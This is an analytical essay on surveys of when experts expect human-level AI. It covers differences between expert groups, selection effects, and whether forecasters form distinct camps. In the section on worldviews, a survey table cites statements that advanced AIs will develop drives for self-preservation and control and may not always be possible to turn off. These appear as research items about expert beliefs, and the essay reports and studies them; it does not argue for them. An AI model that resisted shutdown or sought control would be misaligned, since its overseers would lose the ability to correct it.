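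The most striking result came in September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The 2054 forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and was slightly later than the previous year's forecast of 2050. LEAP's experts had come closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

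In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expected within six months happened within six to 18 months.

At the start of 2025, company leaders were forecasting AGI in two to five years. If his rule also applies to these forecasts, and the waits stretch by a factor of one to three, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040, a much wider range than the leaders gave. The rule was fitted to six-month predictions, however, and may not work for forecasts of several years.

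Todd's scoring has some weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had a stake in the outcome because he thought in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Several of the misses also share a cause. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming together, so someone who failed to foresee them was wrong on every row. Still, he openly counts his own errors, and the XPT results from an earlier period point in the same direction.

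*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Adjusting researchers' dates for human-level AI to account for past forecasting errors gives different results depending on which forecasts are used. In August 2025 Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, about five years later. AI reached 94% in 13 months, roughly five times as fast. If LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI shrank by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2031. The forecasts about GDP and employment needed no correction, and using them as the guide would leave the date at 2050.

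So the size of the correction depends on whether human-level AI is more like a mathematics benchmark or more like a change in the economy. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job, including those whose results a computer can't check, and HLMI also covers surgery and plumbing. The recent misses are good evidence that people underestimated how fast AI would improve on problems whose answers a computer can check. They are weaker evidence about everything else, but they probably still count for something, because many people who gave late dates did so partly because they believed hard mathematics was decades away.

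Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so their errors don't provide a reliable automatic correction for new ones. The predictions of Michie's respondents were mostly too early. By 2023, the 2016 respondents' predictions also looked too early on most tasks, but forecasts made from 2022 to 2025 were too late. Adjusting the 2022 forecasts for earlier errors would probably have made them less accurate.

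Forecasts of human-level AI have hardly been tested. The median respondent in 2012 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and it didn't arrive, which the forecast implied was 90% likely. The next date to check is 2027, because the 2023 survey's forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by then. If HLMI arrives by 2027, most of the researchers' forecasts will have been far too late, but its absence would be almost no evidence about whether 2047 is a good guess.

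## Do the answers depend on which experts are asked?

Predicted dates for human-level AI depend on which experts are asked, and can differ by anywhere from a couple of years to several decades. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. The groups' answers were similar on some questions and very different on others.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

The table gives the median years by which each group expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The last column gives each group's median estimate of the chance that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom call such machines superintelligence.

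| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
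| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The groups' estimates of when HLMI will have a 50% chance of existing differ by at most ten years, and three of them are within two years of each other. Their estimates for a 90% chance differ by up to 28 years. The groups disagree most about superintelligence. The AGI researchers thought it very likely within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave it at most a 50% chance.

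The differences in dates between groups are small compared with those within each group. The standard deviation of the 50% dates, which measures their spread, was between 110 and 200 years, though a few very late answers probably account for much of that. The comparison also depends on the kind of average. The AGI researchers' median date for HLMI was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, but their mean date was one year later, 2073 instead of 2072.

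No group was the most sceptical on most questions, so the groups don't look like camps. The Greek researchers gave the latest date for a 90% chance of human-level AI but also the earliest for a 10% chance, which looks more like uncertainty than scepticism. The most-cited authors doubted superintelligence the most, yet their 90% date was only five years after the AGI researchers'. The philosophy conference was the most natural venue for critics of AI, but its participants never gave the most or least sceptical answers. When Müller and Bostrom asked about consequences, the philosophers and the AGI researchers were more worried, giving an existential catastrophe average chances of 18% and 24%, compared with 6% and 8% in the other two groups.

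Only the AGI researchers fit their label reasonably well. They gave the earliest dates for a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and were by far the most confident about superintelligence. Among them, 46% listed whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) as one of the most promising routes to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. The groups otherwise chose much the same methods.

The AGI researchers also supplied 42% of all the answers, so they have a large effect on the totals. The survey's overall date of 2040 is the same as theirs, and no other group had a median before 2048. The overall 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years is higher than that of any of the other three groups. Averaging the four groups' medians, so that each group counts equally, would move the date to 2047 and the chance to about 64%.

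### People who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom contacted the groups in different ways. They announced the survey at the AGI conferences, which they had hosted, and sent it out about ten days later. They wrote to people from the philosophy conference more than a year after the event. The most-cited authors got a personal email, mostly from strangers. Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list, and many members may never have read the message. The gap between the 65% and 10% response rates therefore reflects how each group was contacted as well as how enthusiastic it was.

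The median answer may also differ from the whole group's median because some people didn't respond. Suppose that all 39 people from the AGI conferences who didn't answer expected HLMI later than everyone who did. The median for all 111 would then be the 56th-earliest of the 72 answers. If the 39 all expected it earlier, the median would be the 17th-earliest. Either way, it falls within the range of answers that Müller and Bostrom received. In the other three groups most people didn't answer, so in the worst case the true median could be any year. Opinion among those who didn't answer is surely not that one-sided, but applying the Greek median of 2050 to the whole group assumes that the 26 who answered resemble the other 224.

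Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three late replies, which conflict and don't settle whether non-respondents were more sceptical. The reply from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date at least 35 years after that group's median. The two from the most-cited authors gave 50% dates averaging around 2025, 25 years before their group's median. Müller and Bostrom observe that the philosopher's date was earlier than the group's mean of 2092. But very late answers distort the median less than the mean, and compared with the median, this reply supports the worry that silent philosophers were more sceptical. They made no such check on the AGI researchers, whom they thought already biased towards early dates, or on the Greek association, where they couldn't tell who had answered.

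Later surveys have had better checks for response bias. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared response rates across different kinds of researcher. Most rates were similar, and they found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Such comparisons can use only what the organisers know about the people who didn't answer, which rarely includes their opinions about AI.

### Working on AGI and expecting it early

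The oldest survey devoted to AGI researchers took place in March 2009 at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI*, asked 21 attendees when AI would reach several milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for matching a third-grader (about nine years old), 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. All 21 gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people probably attend such a conference because they are optimistic.

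Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, that the results broadly agreed with the AI@50 poll of 2006. That is hard to accept, because the contrast between the two meetings is much more striking than the similarity. At AI@50, about 82% of the votes were for more than 50 years or never.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 replies at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks were 2028, 2050 and 2150. According to Müller and Bostrom, the audience overlapped considerably with that of AGI-09, where the 90% dates had been 2075 for the Turing test and 2100 for Nobel-quality research. Similar audiences thus gave 90% dates at least 50 years apart, perhaps because the questions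 differed or so few people answered.

The Oxford respondents included philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between disciplines on the questions they compared, although their list of those questions doesn't include the dates. With only six philosophers and eight AI and robotics researchers, a test could have detected only a very large difference.

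AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts published predictions by who made them, to see whether AGI researchers expect human-level AI earlier than other AI researchers do. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 statements), 2051 for other AI researchers (16), 2031 for futurists (6) and 2101 for everyone else (6). The gap between AGI and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 among the least optimistic. These samples are small, and the predictions were made over at least 12 years.

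Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, made a cleaner comparison. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen people at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Everyone got the same questions, which avoided the term AGI and asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. Of those who agreed to take part, 119 of 286 (42%) in the mainstream group and 45 of 120 (38%) in the Prague group finished the survey. (The paper prints different percentages, which don't match its counts.) Unlike in 2012, the people most interested in AGI weren't more likely to answer.

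They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of the conference while holding a person's job, region and gender fixed:

log(wait) = β₀ + β(job) + β(region) + β(conference) + β(gender) + error

The wait is the number of years until respondents expected a 50% chance of a given system. For a single system that could do 99% of human tasks, the coefficient for attending the Prague conference was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, people in Prague expected a wait e^(−0.774), or about 0.46, times as long as similar people at mainstream conferences did. For example, if someone at a mainstream conference expected 50 years, a similar person in Prague would expect about 23.

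Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, because their 10% and 90% dates were closer together. But the gap between those dates was 0.47 times the other group's, nearly the same ratio as for the forecast wait, so the two groups were about equally uncertain relative to the length of that wait.

Conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in people's answers, depending on the question. So the conference a person attended is a poor guide to that person's forecast, even though the difference between the conferences is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

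### Experts and newspaper readers

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* compares experts with non-experts. In early 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked three groups about HLMI, using the 2012 wording: authors from two leading AI conferences, robotics researchers, and readers of The Conversation, a news and comment website.

| Group | Respondents | 10% | 50% | 90% |
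|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Website readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The last date people could choose was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so 2109 and 2118 are rough guesses about where the later answers would have fallen.

Walsh suspected that AGI researchers had made the 2012 dates too early, and his own experts did give later ones. AGI researchers can't fully explain the difference, because the most-cited authors surveyed in 2012 gave 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance, 11 and 39 years before Walsh's AI researchers. The order of Walsh's questions may have contributed. Before asking about HLMI, he asked whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. In the AI Impacts surveys, similar questions about occupations came just before the question on full automation,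 which drew very late dates. But the website's readers also answered Walsh's questions about the 70 occupations, so the order doesn't explain why their 50% date was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers'.

Outsiders gave the earliest dates in Walsh's survey and the latest in AI Impacts' collection of predictions. Neither sample represents the public. Walsh recruited outsiders through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. People who click on such an article and then fill in a survey about machines taking jobs may be unusually impressed by AI. AI Impacts had only six predictions from outsiders.

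### Companies and universities

More recent evidence concerns where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will automate AI research, so they bear on human-level AI only indirectly.

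Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Some individuals held views more typical of the other group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at one of the companies expected change to be gradual.

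Field and colleagues call this a "schism between Silicon Valley and academia", which seems strong for a comparison of seven people with nine. They invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. They used the AI model Claude to sort the interviewees' positions into categories, and a single researcher developed the themes. They don't claim to measure opinion in the field, and the interviews are more useful for learning the reasons people gave for their views.

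Answers may depend on country as well as employer. Grace and colleagues found that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community told Field and colleagues that it widely doubts an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. These findings are compatible, because someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion. However, the claim about Chinese researchers is based only on a few people's impressions of their colleagues.

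The narrowest range of dates comes from people who work on the dangers of AI. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked their guests when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. Nobody gave a date after 2045, so every answer was earlier than 2047, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The 2023 survey was more than two years older and asked about a harder target. But LEAP's conditional date for AGI, from a few months after the summit survey, was still 2050.

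Critics objected that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, then gave them essays to read before asking for their views. One organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading much, and had thought about the questions long before. The essays probably affected the predicted dates less than the choice of guests did, since the disputed essays were about which risks deserve more attention.

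### Belief, belonging or knowledge

These differences have three likely explanations. People may join a group because of what they already believe, the group may change what they believe, or its members may know something that others don't. Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested all three.

Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies, and AI Impacts made a similar argument about AGI researchers years earlier. This effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 students all know the same things about AI, but half expect human-level AI in 2040 and half in 2080. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second go on to work on AGI, 50 of the resulting 60 researchers will be people who expected it in 2040.

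| | Expect 2040 | Expect 2080 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on AGI | 50 | 10 | 2040 |
| Do something else | 450 | 490 | 2080 |

The medians are now 40 years apart, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Nearly all of the distortion is among the AGI researchers, 83% of whom expect the early date. The others are still almost evenly split, with 52% expecting the late date.

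AI Impacts estimates that this kind of selection makes AGI researchers' predicted dates too early by at most about 20 years, the gap between their predictions and those of other AI researchers. That limit holds only if working on AGI doesn't also make people more cautious. If AGI researchers had found the problem harder than they expected, selection would have to shift their predictions by more than 20 years to produce the same gap.

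The interviews also support the second explanation, that groups shape their members' beliefs. All of the company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and several said that their leaders encourage this. A PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a student's work said of academic culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Such pressure may affect what people say in public more than what they believe. If so, the gap between the groups should be smaller in an anonymous survey than in a conference debate.

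Financial incentives could bias experts' answers in either direction. Companies have to impress investors, while one interviewee thought that academics who talk about AGI worry about losing funding. The AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 don't seem to have been trying to attract money. Most of them thought that even $100 billion a year in funding would make little difference to the dates they predicted, and Goertzel and colleagues took this as a sign of sincerity, since the money would have gone to people like them.

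Following the same people over time would show whether belonging to a group changes its members' views, but few surveys do this. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when machine-learning researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, even though the 2019 definition of HLMI was easier to meet. Three more years in the field had apparently made them more cautious. They came from machine learning in general, so the result doesn't show how joining an AGI group or a leading company affects people's forecasts.

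The four interviewees who had left such companies had chosen to work there and had seen the technology from inside, but they no longer had the same colleagues or employer. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed. Leaving may have freed some of them to doubt, or people with doubts may be more likely to leave.

As for knowledge, company researchers see new models early, and one interviewee said they also remember the objections of two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". Seeing a model six months early is a good reason to move a forecast by months, or perhaps by a few years if the model shows that a supposed obstacle has gone, but it can't easily justify a difference of decades. It is also hard to think of anything AGI researchers knew in 2009 or 2012 that the field's most-cited authors didn't.

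Yet some of the AGI researchers' early dates now look too late. Language models could do a nine-year-old's schoolwork years before 2030. If the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem counts as Nobel-level research (there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics), AI reached that milestone 19 years before the AGI-09 median. This doesn't prove that the attendees had special knowledge, because a group that attracts people who predict early dates will look wise whenever progress is fast.

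Selection is probably the main reason AGI researchers and safety leaders give earlier dates than other experts. For company researchers, the three explanations are harder to separate, and each may account for part of the difference. All three are compatible with experts responding to evidence. 80,000 Hours looked at five kinds of expert, including company leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters, and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. If group loyalty fixed people's dates, they wouldn't all have moved in the same direction after the same public results.

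## Do experts really fall into separate types?

Anyone can divide adults into tall and short, and the words are useful, but tall people aren't a separate type. Heights vary smoothly, so the dividing line could go anywhere. Antagonists, neutral experts and enthusiasts may be like that too. They would be real types of expert if:

- answers to a question bunched around a few values, with few people in between
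- views on different questions went together, so that one of a person's answers made the others easy to guess
- membership lasted, so that people mostly stayed in the same camp for years

No published survey seems to have checked all of this on the same people, and much of the evidence concerns AI's impact or dangers rather than when human-level AI will arrive.

### Do answers bunch together?

On many of its questions, the expert panel LEAP asks for a range as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's range, pooled the curves, and split the variance of the result into two parts:

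total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across the panel's first three waves, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts made up 51%. So the typical expert's uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement among experts. Members of the public were surer of their own forecasts, with individual uncertainty making up 37% of the variance. The questions covered topics such as the share of work done with AI's help, not the date of human-level AI.

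Camps could still exist despite an even split. Suppose the panel consisted of two equal camps, and everyone in a camp gave the same bell-shaped forecast. With a 49–51 split, the centres of the two bells would be 2.04 standard deviations apart. Two equal bells merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so the pooled curve would be almost flat on top, and nobody could identify the two camps from it.

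The split is evidence against experts forming confident camps that are far apart. If the camps' centres were six standard deviations apart, with almost nothing in between, disagreement would account for 90% of the variance.

The experts' individual answers are more informative than the pooled curve. The experts were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter said 30% or less, a quarter said 81% or more, and half gave answers in between. That looks more like a broad spread than two clusters, although quartiles could hide a small gap.

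The best evidence that experts bunch into groups is that, in the 2023 survey, their probabilities of full automation of labour by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. But probabilities can cluster at these extremes even when the dates experts expect are evenly spread. The example below uses seven invented researchers whose dates for a 50% chance are spaced 20 years apart. Each one's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years.

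| Year of 50% chance | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 | 2120 | 2140 | 2160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |

A chart of the seven probabilities would show two clusters, because four of them are within three points of 0% or 100%, but a chart of the dates would show no clusters. The survey's usual results can't show whether experts fall into separate groups, because they combine everyone's answers into one curve.

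Experts don't divide neatly by profession either. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This doesn't fit well with the common belief that economists doubt AI while people in AI companies believe in it. The groups were small, though, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

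The experts' written reasons sound much more divided than their numbers. One expert thought there was a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another wrote "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." A third was torn between two stories, one in which AI is overhyped and one in which people cling to the idea that intelligence is unique to humans. A typology would have to place her in one of the camps or call her neutral, and either label would miss that she finds both stories persuasive.

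### Do views on different questions go together?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, claims to have found two distinct worldviews among AI experts. In one, AI is a "controllable tool". In the other, it is an "uncontrollable agent". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of the nine define the worldviews:

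| Worldview | Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| Tool | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Tool | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Agent | Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Agent | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

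Field calculated the correlation between each pair of statements and drew a link wherever it was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The resulting map shows which statements go together, but the method doesn't sort people or test whether they fall into two groups. Correlations like these can also appear when people differ only by degree, as they do in height and weight.

A correlation of 0.25 is also weak. If half of a group holds one belief and half holds another, this correlation means that about 62 people in 100 hold both or neither, compared with 50 if the beliefs were unrelated. The figures in the table also imply a good deal of overlap between the worldviews. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have held both beliefs, one from each worldview.

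Field chose the statements for the map after seeing which had the strongest correlations, so the pattern looks tidier than it would with the full set of answers. The published percentages suggest that the sample included only about eight safety researchers, most of whom came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also belonged to. A few people with strong, similar views can raise the correlations in a sample this small.

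People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to hold the tool beliefs. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", a term for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who already worry about AI could equally be the ones who read about it. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, on AI's risks or on a more ordinary AI topic, and found no clear change in their views. Their worldviews may be robust, as Field thinks, or one short passage may simply have little effect.

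None of the five statements is about whether or when human-level AI will arrive. The two statements that come closest were not part of either worldview. With AGI defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 42% thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Field says the first view was highly correlated with other beliefs, so a person's timeline may well be linked to their other views. The 2022 survey of language researchers also found a real link between two opinions about AGI, but nearly a third of respondents held one without the other.

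### Opposite sides that agree about arrival

Some of the clearest camps in the debate are about danger, and they largely disappear when the question is whether human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment from April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who thought it quite likely. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median answers:

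| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, by 2100, of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

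The skeptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century. On the usual definition, a typical member of either group would be an enthusiast. Most of the skeptics expected human-level AI but doubted that it would take over soon after it arrived. Some of them expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people.

Eight weeks of arguing barely moved either side. The skeptics had started by estimating the risk at 0.10%, and the concerned group at 25%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found, due by 2030, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups therefore look like lasting camps, at least on risk. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how many experts fall between the two groups. The organisers also stress that people within each group disagreed about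 which dangers were most likely.

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to look for the causes of such disagreements. They used several language models to pick out 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. They then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones.

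Speakers on opposite sides of the existential risk debate disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, but rarely about present facts or what matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Arguments about danger are therefore partly arguments about timelines, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

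How divided the speakers were also depended on the topic:

| Topic | Conclusions | Neutral | Opposed pairs that really contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 209 | 8% | 82% |
| Jobs | 120 | 15% | 37% |
| Human relationships | 98 | 34% | 26% |

On jobs, nearly two thirds of the pairs that seemed to set an optimist against a pessimist were compatible, so one person could have held both conclusions. Some speakers did reach both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic, so Koçak and colleagues had to exclude pairs in which both conclusions came from the same speaker.

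The speakers are podcast guests, who get invited because they have something striking to say, so the 8% is a poor estimate of how many experts are neutral. The method also uses language models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

### Do people stay where they are?

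The large surveys of AI researchers provide little evidence about whether experts stay in the same camp, because they mostly reach new people each time. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

LEAP does follow the same people. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the ten-level scale described earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The averages rose only slightly, partly because the upward and downward changes offset each other.

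The 74% figure is weaker evidence of a stable panel than it may seem, because one level is a big step on this scale. A person who first compared AI to credit cards (level 7) and later to electricity (level 8) counts among the 74%. Some agreement would also arise by chance. If answers had a standard deviation of one level, two unrelated people would be within a level of each other about 52% of the time.

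The same panelists look much less settled when sorted by the level of impact they considered most likely. The share of experts who chose electricity's level rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them changed their choice. The most common choice among superforecasters rose by one level. These forecasts concern AI's impact, so an expert could have changed her mind about how quickly businesses would adopt AI without changing her view of when AI would match people.

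Public changes of mind are more dramatic. In November 2026, after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic, many people moved their dates forward:

- The AI Futures Project's team had written the *AI 2027* scenario. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance before 2029 of an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down.
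- The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic abilities to learn on the job. By November he expected superintelligence by 2030, as Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, explains.
- Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, was "shortening my timelines again".

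In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a news story on the same shift, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

Most of this movement was within one camp. Someone whose forecast moves from 2029 to 2027 was an enthusiast before and still is. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team had moved the other way and pushed its dates back. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the newspaper that many others had done the same over the past year because they had realised how uneven AI's abilities were. A team that moves its dates later and then earlier within a year seems to be responding to evidence, perhaps too readily, rather than defending a fixed position.

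Patel comes closest to having changed sides, but he hasn't taken back his old argument. He still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to take over all office work, but he has changed his forecast of how long the weaknesses of such systems will last.

These examples are a poor basis for estimating the size of the shift, because people who change their minds write about it and people who don't usually have no reason to. The movement also wasn't all in one direction, even that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected many of the November revisions but noted that many skeptics remained, and thought some people were revising their dates too far too fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them on reflection.

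People also fail to change their minds on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covered scholars who had worked with an opponent on a joint study. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

### Ten people, two rules

Even if opinions never changed, the camps would still depend on the sorting rule. An enthusiast is supposed to think human-level AI "likely within decades or sooner", which leaves open how likely and how many decades. Here are two reasonable ways to fill that in:

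- By date: enthusiasts expect a 50% chance by 2050. Antagonists expect it after 2100 or never. Everyone else is neutral.
- By confidence: enthusiasts give at least a 90% chance by 2100. Antagonists give at most 25%. Everyone else is neutral.

| Invented respondent | Year of 50% chance | Chance by 2100 | Camp by date | Camp by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2032 | 97% | Enthusiastic | Enthusiastic |
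| 2 | 2035 | 70% | Enthusiastic | Neutral |
| 3 | 2040 | 95% | Enthusiastic | Enthusiastic |
| 4 | 2045 | 80% | Enthusiastic | Neutral |
| 5 | 2048 | 75% | Enthusiastic | Neutral |
| 6 | 2055 | 95% | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
| 7 | 2065 | 92% | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
| 8 | 2105 | 48% | Antagonistic | Neutral |
| 9 | 2120 | 35% | Antagonistic | Neutral |
| 10 | never | 5% | Antagonistic | Antagonistic |

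Sorting the ten people by date gives five enthusiasts, two neutrals and three antagonists. Sorting them by confidence gives four enthusiasts, five neutrals and one antagonist. Seven people change camps, and no one is neutral in both sortings.

Respondent 2 is the clearest case. She thinks present methods will probably succeed by 2035, but that if they don't, the field may be stuck for a very long time. By date, she is nearly the most enthusiastic respondent. By confidence, she is less enthusiastic than respondent 7, who expects human-level AI thirty years later but has little doubt that it will come. The two rules rank them differently even though both use the same kind of forecast and neither includes questions about goals or dangers.

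If the ten had formed separate types, with a cluster of confident early dates, a cluster of "never" and nobody in between, both rules would have produced the same camps. A survey could easily test for this by sorting its respondents in several ways and reporting how many of them change camps.

### What typologies get wrong

A typology usually combines several questions into one scale. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) shows that such a scale can poorly describe even one researcher's reaction to one report. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it down. Tadepalli goes further and argues that METR's report has no bearing on that last step. He says people who forecast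 late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that it can collect the data it would need to master other fields. It's unclear where to put someone on a scale from antagonist to enthusiast if they have moved a long way on one of these questions and not at all on the other.

The names of the camps also carry judgements. Field mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults in a debate that has started to turn tribal, but also compares skepticism about AI safety to skepticism about climate science, which few skeptics would accept as a neutral description. Flattering labels are a problem too, because most people would rather be called "concerned" or "responsible" than not, whatever they think about AI. If a survey asked respondents to choose their own camp, the totals would partly measure how much people liked the names.

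Writers also tend to treat famous people as representative of everyone else. Field introduces the disagreement about risk with Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. But most of Field's respondents were not at the extremes. The average answer to each of the three tool statements was within a quarter of a point of the middle of the five-point scale.

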